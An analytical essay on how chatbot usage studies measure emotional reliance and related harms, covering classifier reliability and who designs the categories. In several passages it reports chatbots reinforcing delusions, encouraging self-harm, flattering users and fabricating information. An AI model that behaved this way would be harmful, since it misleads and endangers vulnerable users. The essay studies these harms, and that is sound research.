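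The 1.9% leaves out a lot of emotional use because OpenAI's classifier gives each message only one topic. A request for help wording a text to an estranged brother probably counts as Writing, and a question about coping with panic attacks might count as health or self-care. Games and role-play are a separate topic, with 0.4% of messages.

Anthropic's team started with about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts. They removed those in which Claude produced content, such as stories or fictional dialogue, and used a classifier to find the "affective" conversations among the rest. Role-play counted only if the user had written at least four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample.

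Anthropic's 2.9% covers a broader category than OpenAI's topic. It includes interpersonal advice and coaching, so a conversation about job-search strategy can count. Some of the counselling conversations came from professionals drafting clinical documents. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, so most of the 2.9% was advice. OpenAI's scheme would probably put much of that advice under Practical Guidance, so the two companies' figures are close partly by coincidence.

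Anthropic notes that earlier research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also found low rates of emotional engagement with ChatGPT. OpenAI found emotional topics more often in voice conversations, which Anthropic's text-only study didn't cover.

The 11% has a different denominator, which is posts and conversations from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email. An 11% share was enough for first place because the ranking divides AI use into many narrow categories. The share was 5% a year earlier, but the increase could mean that people now write about such use more openly.

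In November 2025, The Washington Post analyzed about 47,000 English conversations from a set of 93,268 shared ChatGPT conversations it had downloaded from the Internet Archive. Few people would share a link to a nightly conversation about loneliness, so how often a topic appears in this sample is a poor guide to private use. The sample is more useful for studying ChatGPT's replies, which opened with a variation of "yes" or "correct" nearly 17,500 times, almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". That may partly reflect the questions people asked, but classifying the conversations by topic would not have revealed the pattern.

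None of these figures measures reliance. A person who once asks how to apologise to a friend and a person who can't go a day without Claude both count toward Anthropic's 2.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't analyse individual users over time, which made emotional dependency difficult to study. It also left extreme usage and the reinforcement of delusions for separate research. The growth of Expressing in the four-country study doesn't measure reliance either, because nearly all the conversations checked under that label contained a request.

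### How the harm came to notice

Individual cases drew attention to the problem before usage statistics did. By June 2025, anecdotes about people turning to chatbots for emotional support were widespread. That month, Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) described Anthropic's study as the company's first formal acknowledgement of this use. Axios also reported that bots had reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm.

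Clinicians saw some of the most serious cases. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical reports of AI-associated delusions that required psychiatric hospitalisation. Other cases reached the courts. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

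OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems at times "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", and said it was working to improve safeguards in long conversations, among other things. It had already acknowledged, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, that it had paid too little attention to deeply personal advice.

A lawsuit contains allegations and a case report covers one patient, so neither can show how common a harm is. But both can describe one person's experience over months, which the usage studies did not do.

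The usage studies gave a reassuring impression. OpenAI called self-expression a "niche" activity when it announced its 2025 results, and United Nations University listed AI companionship among the myths about ChatGPT. Most users probably do treat ChatGPT as a tool, but more than a million others can still be strongly attached to it.

### The categories OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave estimates for three groups of users. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported the work. For each group, OpenAI wrote a guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing the signs to look for and what good and bad replies look like.

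The estimates for each group consist of a share of weekly users and a share of messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note. A share of 0.15% looks negligible, but

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

| Category | Share of weekly users | People a week, if 800 million use ChatGPT | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
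| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because a user can show signs from several categories. The two figures for suicide use different definitions, so their ratio would be meaningless.

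The share of users who show signs of emotional attachment is five times the share of messages that do. At the July 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, 0.03% of messages is 780,000 a day, or about 5.5 million a week. That is four or five a week for each of the 1.2 million people. Their other messages may be about recipes or spreadsheets. An analyst who read 10,000 random messages would expect to find three with signs of attachment, but one who read a week of messages from 10,000 random users would expect to find 15 people who showed them.

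The old topic category, relationships and personal reflection, can't substitute for the new one, emotional reliance. It covers 1.9% of messages, more than 60 times the new category's share, and most of those messages have nothing to do with attachment to a chatbot. It probably also misses some signs of attachment, such as when someone asks for a dinner recipe and adds that ChatGPT is the only one they talk to now. In a later post on recognising risk, OpenAI acknowledges that signals can be spread across several messages or appear within otherwise ordinary conversations.

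Defining emotional reliance as a category also led OpenAI to add it, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future models.

### What the 1.2 million leaves open

The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's attachment or distress. Some people who write about suicide were already planning it before they opened the app, and a good reply may have led some of them to call a friend. Finding out whether ChatGPT makes suicidal thoughts more common would require comparing its users with similar people who don't use it. The count also excludes people who never mention their distress to the chatbot.

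Many of the 1.2 million could be false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.1% of 800 million users are truly over-reliant, and that a classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 wrongly, which still adds up to 1.2 million, or 0.15% of users. It would also miss 160,000 over-reliant users. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish the real ones with its estimates.

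A weekly count of 1.2 million people also doesn't show how long they stay in the category. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to about 62 million, if nobody appeared twice. The low end would suggest lasting dependence and the high end many brief episodes, which call for different kinds of help.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to about 80% fewer replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance, but it didn't give the starting rate in ordinary traffic. An 80% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. With 5.5 million relevant messages a week, the first would leave 550,000 bad replies and the second 55,000. The clinicians who rated replies also agreed with each other on what counts as a bad reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

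### A severity scale for attachment and reliance

Anthropic researchers have since tried to separate mild cases from serious ones. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that Claude might "disempower" users. They use the term to mean leaving people with false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements, or leading them to act against their own values.

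A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as technical tasks, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three covered the kinds of disempowerment, and the other four covered circumstances that might make it more likely, including attachment and reliance.

| Level | Attachment | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
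| None | A working relationship focused on tasks | Claude is one tool among many |
| Mild | A comfortable bond with pleasant routines | Habitual checking, or some discomfort without it |
| Moderate | Strong attachment, with Claude replacing other relationships | Difficulty functioning, and distress when Claude is unavailable |
| Severe | The user's sense of identity depends on Claude | The user can't function without Claude |

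Severe cases were rare. Claude confirmed delusions or fabricated information badly enough to count as severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the same rates would give about 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential and more than 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

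About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of traffic, so it lowered the overall rate.

Most of these ratings describe what could happen, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. But some users did report back, including a few who had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later said that they regretted it and that the words weren't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues found signs of such unwanted actions in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably minimum figures, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to report it.

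Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that relied on ratings to find this harm could therefore mistake some of the worst conversations for successes. These conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who leave feedback may have changed during that time.

The main weakness for studying reliance is that privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could detect reliance only when a user expressed it. A nurse who came back every night for three months would look like about ninety separate people, most of whom showed no sign of a problem.

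### Following the same people over time

Donated chat histories avoid this problem. *Bowling with ChatGPT* recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants used their right under European data protection law to obtain their own ChatGPT records, then donated 138,000 conversations containing 825,000 turns, from December 2022 to January 2026. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and the average history covered almost two years. In WildChat, by contrast, nearly 95% of users had only one conversation.

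Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance. Mental health topics increased by 19% between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o periods. More participants began to treat ChatGPT as a companion, and those conversations grew longer. Participants treated ChatGPT as human-like in 22.5% of their messages, while ChatGPT described itself as human-like in 47.1% of its own. ChatGPT's rate doubled over the period. A classifier applied only to users' messages would miss how ChatGPT describes itself.

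Participants followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in almost 50% of conversations, up from about 11%. Longer conversations may explain part of that increase, because each extra turn is another chance to follow a suggestion.

These trends describe committed users, since the study excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT briefly and gave up. It also measured how people used ChatGPT rather than their well-being, and someone who treats it as a companion may be happier for it.

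Researchers can also study emotional use by labeling the chatbot's responses. Chu and colleagues sorted users' turns into five categories, including distress and requests for help, and the chatbot's turns into seven, including advice, follow-up questions and agreement with a belief. They applied these categories to about 47,000 turns from GPT-4.1 and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. Usage statistics for ChatGPT and Claude don't cover these apps, although 72% of US teenagers have tried an AI companion.

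GPT-4.1 tended to answer distress with advice, while Replika asked questions and responded warmly. In a four-week study with 110 participants, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. This could make it harder to notice that a user was getting worse, even if each reply looked acceptable.

For its 2026 research on "personal guidance", Anthropic sampled a million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. The filter keeps heavy users from dominating the figures, but it also removes the repeat visits in which reliance would appear.

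### Does the amount of use matter?

Usage counts can also mislead, because the same number of hours may help one person and isolate another. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) compared Claude users' survey answers with records of their use. Users' well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. The company asked about life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew themselves, and their relationships. Active minutes, active days and number of conversations on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of these, even among the heaviest users.

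Using AI deliberately rather than out of habit correlated with all four measures: self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which ranges here from 3% for life satisfaction to 13% for self-knowledge.

The method may have favoured this result. People rated both their intentions and their well-being in a survey, so someone in a good mood might have given positive answers about both. Data on how much they used Claude came from logs, which moods can't affect in the same way. Anthropic also wrote its own questions instead of using established psychological scales, and only 28% of participants answered the second survey. People who had stopped using Claude, or whose lives had got worse, may have been less likely to reply.

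Between the surveys, participants' sense of their own capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale overall, but by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. A quarter of that age group said that AI had made one of their skills worse. Anthropic found that increased use of Claude didn't explain the decline. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which may have contributed.

An experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

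Yet 84.4% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity. Their written answers suggest an explanation. Without a chatbot, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If a student asks ChatGPT about a statistics problem instead of asking a classmate, the log correctly records tutoring but can't show the conversation that didn't happen. Researchers would miss this effect if their taxonomy led them to look for loneliness only in emotional conversations.

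The experiment doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's finding. Comparing heavy and light users shows whether they differ, but not what would happen if the heavy users stopped. The studies also covered different products and addressed different questions. The experiment deserves more weight on whether AI use affects loneliness because it was randomised. Its evidence is still modest, because participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, which may have influenced how lonely they said they felt.

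### When comfort counts as a symptom

A new category can also create a problem by labelling ordinary behaviour as a disorder. Many people get comfort from routines, pets or radio presenters without being counted as having a disorder. Sharma and colleagues write that they "do not aim to pathologize" people who defer to an AI, and they treat attachment as a possible risk factor rather than as harm.

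OpenAI's definition sensibly distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But its published estimate covers *potentially* heightened attachment, which may be a much larger group. A hypothetical widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening, looks forward to it, and still plays cards with friends on Fridays would count as healthy under OpenAI's written definition. A classifier given only his affectionate messages might flag him anyway, because the card games don't appear in the log.

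Such an error does little harm in a published total, but it matters more when a label or guideline changes how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI trains its models to encourage real-world connection when a conversation suggests emotional reliance. That encouragement could help someone who has stopped seeing friends, but it could feel like a reproach to someone who is housebound and has few friends left.

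FLARE's *Anthropic just surveyed 81,000 people* makes this case for users with close ties to AI. In FLARE's own survey, 83.3% of respondents said that disruptions such as model changes or new safeguards had significantly harmed their well-being. When a safeguard interrupted an intimate moment, 65% felt it both physically and emotionally. FLARE's respondents probably have unusually strong attachments, so these percentages can't describe chatbot users in general. FLARE attributes the distress to the safeguards, but a clinician could see it as a sign of dependence. Whether an analyst classifies these answers as "harm from interruption" or "emotional reliance" determines which problem appears in the statistics.

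Users often recognise both the benefits and the risks of emotional support from AI. FLARE reports that among the 80,508 people Anthropic interviewed, those who valued this support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. The general public is more negative. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more US adults think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help. This is evidence of opinion rather than harm, but it suggests that a label for emotional use could easily become a stigma.

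Dropping the category would again hide people in trouble within a 1.9% topic. It would be better to label comfort and impairment separately, by asking whether the user seeks comfort or company from the chatbot and whether the user describes losing sleep, work or relationships because of it. The widower would get a yes only to the first question. Someone who has stopped answering friends' calls to keep chatting would get a yes to both, and only users with two yeses would be counted as emotionally reliant.

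## Checking whether the categories and labels can be trusted

A label such as "the user is losing sleep because of the chatbot" is useful only if two people who read the same conversation usually agree on whether it applies. If they don't, a classifier has no definite answer to match. Analysts should therefore check that people agree on a category before they test the classifier.

### Do people agree with each other?

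The simplest measure is the percentage of conversations to which two people give the same label, but it misleads when one label is very common. If two people each labelled 95% of conversations "harmless" at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labelers would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. A Cohen's kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.8 are almost perfect and values between 0.4 and 0.6 are moderate. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more labelers.

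Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) reported an unusually low kappa for their own labels in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time. They wanted to know how often the chatbot completed the user's task, and separately labelled the same 254 English WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on 157, or 62%. But one chose "completed" 211 times and the other 138, and given how often each used each label, they would have agreed on 49% by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.62 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.25.

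In 51 of the 97 disagreements, one person chose "completed" and the other "not completed". Most of these conversations had no task; for example, the user typed "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help. The scheme had no label for such conversations, so neither choice was wrong. If both people had chosen a fourth label, "no task", for all 51, agreement would have been 82% and kappa about 0.70. That is a best case, but it shows why a team should read its disagreements before dropping a category.

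Human raters agree much more on some questions than on others. In *When Less Is More* (2026), three people judged whether 1,000 logged queries were related to work and reached a kappa of 0.87. They had information about the user's job, which most chat studies lack. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people judged whether users' messages were collaborative or directive and reached a kappa of only 0.51. That distinction resembles Anthropic's split between augmentation and automation, so a difference of a few percentage points between the augmentation and automation shares may be weak evidence about how people use AI.

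### Does the classifier agree with people?

The people who check a classifier should label the conversations without seeing its answers. Stein had 14 people assign agent tools to occupational tasks this way. Some earlier studies instead asked people whether the model's choice was acceptable, which is an easier test to pass because several tasks may be acceptable. The blind labels in Stein's study matched the model's for 78% of tool packages and 74% of single tools. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for packages (0.32) than for single tools (0.57), presumably because a few common tasks made chance agreement more likely for packages.

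In the four-country study of donated ChatGPT histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared two classifiers with one researcher's blind labels for 194 conversations.

| | Work, coursework or personal | Asking, Doing or Expressing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 81% |
| Kappa, all countries | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| India | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Brazil | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Pakistan | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Nigeria | 0.76 | 0.44 |

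The purpose and intent classifiers have similar accuracies, but their kappas are far apart. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about a third for purpose and nearly 60% for intent, so the intent classifier's 81% accuracy is a much weaker result than it looks. Its main weakness was overusing the Expressing label. The purpose classifier's most common mistake was labeling personal conversations as work, which it did 15 times, so a study that used it to select work conversations would include some personal ones.

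The country figures rest on about 50 conversations each, so the differences between them may be due to chance. Only one person labelled the conversations, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. A kappa of 0.55 could mean that the classifier is poor or that the question is hard.

Hicke and Tomlinson's classifier reached a kappa of 0.29 with one human labeller and 0.12 with the other. The second labeller agreed with it on just 39% of the test conversations, but Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the two would agree on 81% of all WildChat conversations. The estimate is higher because the test sample contained equal numbers of the classifier's three labels, whereas "completed" dominates WildChat as a whole, and both the labeller and the classifier chose it for most ordinary conversations. The 81% alone would hide how badly the classifier did on apparent failures. The second labeller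 considered 77 of the 98 conversations that the classifier had labelled "not completed" to be completed. Hicke and Tomlinson sensibly treat the label as a rough sign of whether the user had a concrete task.

| Question | Kappa between people | Kappa between classifier and people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the query about work? (*When Less Is More*) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Is the purpose work, coursework or personal? (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | Not measured | 0.82 |
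| Is the user asking, doing or expressing? (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | Not measured | 0.55 |
| Is the message collaborative or directive? (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*) | 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task |
| Did the chatbot complete the task? (Hicke and Tomlinson) | 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.12 |

Agreement is high on the purpose of a conversation, but lower on how the user behaved or how well things turned out. Many harm labels, such as sycophancy or emotional reliance, require the second kind of judgement. A good kappa for topics is therefore no evidence that the same model can label harms.

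A validation result also may not hold for a different model or a different set of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted their topic and intent instructions from an earlier study, in which GPT-4's labels agreed with human labels at kappas of 0.70 and 0.57. They ran the adapted instructions on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that may do worse.

To protect privacy, the researchers in OpenAI's 2025 study did not read users' messages, so they compared the classifiers with human labels on WildChat. That was a reasonable compromise, but WildChat's users differ from typical chatbot users, so the classifiers' mistakes on WildChat may differ from their mistakes on ChatGPT messages. Donated conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts would make a better test set.

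### Why small errors swamp rare harms

Even a good classifier can produce a nearly meaningless figure for a rare harm. Two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real cases it flags (another name for recall), and specificity, c, is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone. If p is prevalence, the share it flags is

q = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

The first term counts real cases and the second counts false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 conversations involve a harm, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%.

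| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The published share would be 1.09%, almost 11 times the true share, and only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be real cases. Trends would also be harder to see, because if the true share doubled to 0.2%, the published share would rise only to 1.18%, which most readers would take for noise.

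Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the correct prevalence. The correction fails when s + c = 1, because the classifier then flags real cases and other conversations at the same rate. It gives a negative estimate when q is smaller than the assumed false-alarm rate, 1 − c. It is also unreliable when the harm is much rarer than the false alarms, since a small error in c can then change the estimate greatly. In the example, assuming a specificity of 98.9% instead of 99% would make the estimate negative.

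Few teams could measure specificity that precisely. If people checked 1,000 harmless conversations, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points, and the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.8%. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 points would require checking roughly 150,000.

Reading the flagged conversations is usually more practical. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, had a language model search British companies' annual reports for statements about AI, including reports of past harm caused by AI. In a test on 474 passages, the model applied the harm label 40 times and was wrong every time. They therefore read all nine passages with that label in the full collection of 24,189 and found that five described real incidents. Forty uses of the label in the test and only nine in the full collection are hard to reconcile unless the classifier or its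 settings changed after the test, which is another reason to check the final labels as well as an earlier trial.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes the same remedy. A random test sample contained too few tasks that explicitly banned AI. The researchers therefore read all 73 submissions that the classifier had flagged as breaking such a ban, and confirmed the ban in 61. That gives a precision of 84% but no estimate of how many cases the classifier missed.

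Missed cases are the harder problem. In the invented example, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations would probably find none of the ten real cases among them. That result would show only that real cases make up less than about 0.3% of the unflagged conversations. Adding the 90 confirmed cases puts prevalence between 0.09% and 0.39%. This range is less precise than the single figure of 1.09%, but it contains the true value.

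### What is in the residual category?

The size of a residual category depends heavily on the classifier's instructions, so a small one is not reliable evidence that a scheme covers nearly everything. Hicke and Tomlinson told their classifier to use "other" only when a conversation "absolutely does not fit" any of the 29 other subjects. It gave that label to 0.7% of conversations from WildChat's less active users. When Suh and Chang applied the AI Observatory's scheme to an earlier WildChat release, 11.0% of conversations got the label "Other Topics". The samples differ, and the Observatory's scheme allows several labels per conversation, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from differences between the schemes.

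Classifiers may also give definite labels to unclear cases. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026), human reviewers chose "uncertain" more often than language models did. A classifier's low count of unclear cases may therefore not mean that few cases are unclear.

Some studies exclude conversations that don't fit their categories. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) assigned health categories by matching words against a dictionary, and kept only health conversations that received both a content label and an intent label. This suits their question about when answers become hard to follow, but conversations that describe symptoms in words missing from the dictionary could drop out of the data.

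Conversations that are left without a topic can also differ systematically from the rest. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's clustering left 5% to 9% of each country's conversations unassigned, typically because they were very short, off-topic, or full of code or mixed languages. In India, 69% of Expressing conversations were in English, compared with 89% of Doing conversations, so the unassigned conversations may contain more than their share of personal disclosures.

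Reading a random sample is the best check, because it can reveal a use that nobody listed. Another check is to let a model create its own labels and see whether any fall outside the scheme. Jaworski and Sutton tried this on 100 passages about AI risks. The model classified 96 of them and produced 107 different labels. The researchers merged these by hand into themes, all of which fitted their ten categories. This suggests that the scheme covers the common risks, but 96 passages can't rule out a missing category that accounts for 2% of the total. People who merge labels by hand may also fit them to the categories they already have in mind.

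### The same conversations under a second scheme

The next test is to relabel the same conversations with a different scheme and cross-tabulate the results. If most conversations with a given harm label fall under one topic, the analyst can make that harm a subcategory of the topic. If they are spread across many topics, the harm needs its own yes-or-no question.

Cross-tabulation also shows what a category contains. In the four-country data, Writing was the largest topic within work conversations, at 28% to 42% depending on the country. Clustering showed that much of the work use was drafting résumés, applying for jobs and preparing for interviews. Some people counted under "work" were apparently looking for work, and bad advice poses a different risk to them than to someone polishing a report for an employer.

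The second scheme can change a study's conclusions. Under OpenAI's topics, none of the differences between men and women remained statistically significant after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella corrected for the number of comparisons. When they analyzed the same conversations under ten themes derived from the clusters, one difference remained significant. In Brazil, programming and technology made up a larger share of men's conversations than of women's, by somewhere between 3 and 11 percentage points. This is partly because ten themes require fewer comparisons than 24 topics, so the correction is milder.

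Disagreement between schemes shows which findings depend on the choice of scheme, but not which scheme is wrong. The same is true of the conflicting measures of occupational use.

### The same scheme on several datasets

Applying one scheme to several datasets shows how much a percentage depends on where the conversations came from. Suh and Chang's October 2026 comparison does this with English conversations from three public datasets.

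| Share of conversations that include | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content generation | 77.4% | 57.3% | 79.5% |
| Information retrieval | 33.5% | 42.0% | 57.8% |
| Advice, guidance and recommendations | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Technology | 45.3% | 46.5% | 66.1% |
| Arts and entertainment | 62.1% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Health and relationships | 37.3% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| News and current affairs | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
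| Adult and illicit content | 4.6% | 10.4% | 1.8% |

Someone worried about people relying on chatbots for advice would find twice as much of it in ShareGPT as in WildChat or LMSYS. Much of that gap probably exists because more happens in each ShareGPT conversation. The shares for all nine functions add up to an average of 3.3 function labels per conversation in ShareGPT, 2.3 in WildChat and 2.1 in LMSYS. Users also extended an earlier task in 60.5% of ShareGPT conversations, at least twice the rate in the other two. Advice makes up 18% of all function labels in ShareGPT and 13% to 14% in the others, so a smaller gap remains after accounting for the number of labels.

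The figures for health and news hardly vary, so they are safer to quote, at least for collections of this kind. For adult and illicit content, classifier errors may make the difference between datasets look smaller than it is. If sensitivity were 90% and specificity 99% in all three datasets, correcting for these errors would give about 0.9% for ShareGPT and 10.6% for LMSYS, widening the gap from sixfold to twelvefold.

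Trends can also differ between datasets. Hicke and Tomlinson applied the same intent categories to 2024 conversations from Bing Copilot and to WildChat data up to September 2024. "Information gathering", or research for a task, rose from 12.7% to 19.2% in Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's most active users, and WildChat's later data also include many automated requests. In its larger public release, templates that recur at least 100 times account for 39% of the roughly 3.2 million conversations. A researcher who had only WildChat could easily have reported the wrong direction of change for the general public.

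### When a company's own model does the labelling

Cai and colleagues list the models that three companies used to match chats to work tasks. Anthropic used Claude to label Claude conversations, and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini for ChatGPT. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o for Copilot, which also runs on OpenAI's models.

A company has good reasons to use its own model as the classifier, since the conversations stay inside the company and the model is cheap to run. The risk is probably small for topic labels, because labeling a conversation as being about recipes doesn't require the model to judge its own answers. The danger is greater when the classifier does judge the chatbot's answers. If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose because the model has learned a false fact, a classifier built on the same model may mark the answer as correct. The classifier's sensitivity would then be lowest for the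 mistakes the chatbot makes most often. A single average error rate would hide this, and the correction formula would fail too.

The choice of model can affect the labels even without any such bias. Stein found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on less than 70% of task labels, so Stein reported only broad task groups and occupations.

Independent researchers have the same problem when they reuse a company's method. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used an OpenAI model to label ChatGPT conversations and acknowledge that their instrument "shares a vendor" with the product. They reduced the risk by comparing the model's labels with human labels and by splitting the clustering among models from three companies. Google's model turned the conversations into numbers, OpenAI's drafted the topic names, and Anthropic's judged them. They also released their instructions and the label for every conversation,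 and offer academics controlled access to part of the text.

A company could do something similar without publishing anyone's chats. It could have a rival's model and two people label a few thousand donated conversations, then publish a table showing which labels each of them confused. This would show whether the results depend on whose model did the labelling. It would not reveal every mistake the models share, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

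### A checklist for readers of a usage report

1. Did at least two people label the same conversations independently? Look for the kappa of the category that matters to you, because a good average can hide a bad category.
2. Did they label without seeing the classifier's answers, and did the conversations come from the product and languages that the report describes?
3. Is the published share much larger than the classifier's false-alarm rate? If it isn't, or the report gives no such rate, don't treat the share as an estimate of a rare harm.
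4. How big is the residual category, what did the instructions say about using it, and has anyone read a sample?
5. Does the finding hold under another scheme or in another dataset?
6. Which company's model assigned the labels, and has anyone repeated the work with a different one?
7. If the report shows a trend, did the model and its instructions stay the same throughout?

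## Who sets the categories

Careful checking can make labels more accurate, but it can't add a category that a scheme's designers left out. AI companies have designed most of the schemes that cover large numbers of conversations. Statistical agencies, independent researchers, regulators and people affected by AI could each help design them, and they would notice different things.

### Companies

AI companies hold the most complete records, a great advantage for studying rare harms. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that Sharma and colleagues found distorted beliefs in 1 of every 1,300 chats and distorted actions in 1 of every 6,000. At those rates, their sample would contain about 1,150 cases of distorted beliefs and 250 of distorted actions. The AI Observatory's pool would contain about 19 and four, too few to show which topics or users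 were most at risk.

Companies sometimes publish unflattering results too. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of conversations asked for this kind of guidance, and compared how often Claude gave excessive validation or praise across topics.

But a company also chooses which questions to ask, and it has little reason to publish a number that could be used against it in court. Balayn and colleagues examined 111 documents published by six developers: AI2 (the Allen Institute for AI), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The documents included marketing pages, policies, developer guides and research reports. The researchers coded each one for seven questions: who uses AI, which system, where, when, what for, why and how. They also recorded whether the answers described actual, potential or projected future use.

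On average, 61% of documents described potential use, 51% actual use and 6% projected use. The gap between potential and actual use was much wider for questions about the interaction itself, such as what people use AI for, at 80% versus 39%. The few documents that covered where people use AI never gave the type of place, such as a home or an office. Knowing whether someone asked about a drug dose at home or on a hospital ward would help separate patients from professionals, which occupational labels often fail to do.

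The largest gap was unintentionally harmful use by ordinary people, which none of the documents discussed, although several discussed deliberate misuse by attackers. Only 11 documents analysed logs on a large scale, and 34% didn't state a method.

The documents behind these figures concern models up to GPT-4o and Claude 4, so they probably predate most of the regular usage reports. They lacked figures such as OpenAI's count of emotionally reliant users. Three of the five researchers work at Microsoft, one of the six developers, but the team published its coded dataset, so others can check its judgements.

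A company that publishes everything it counts will still miss what happens outside its product. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* is based on a list of 24 behaviours of people who use AI well, but only 11 are directly visible in Claude's logs. The other 13 include being honest about AI's role in a piece of work and considering the consequences of sharing it. Anthropic calls these 13 "arguably some of the most consequential", yet a taxonomy based on logs will tend to leave them out.

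### Statistical agencies

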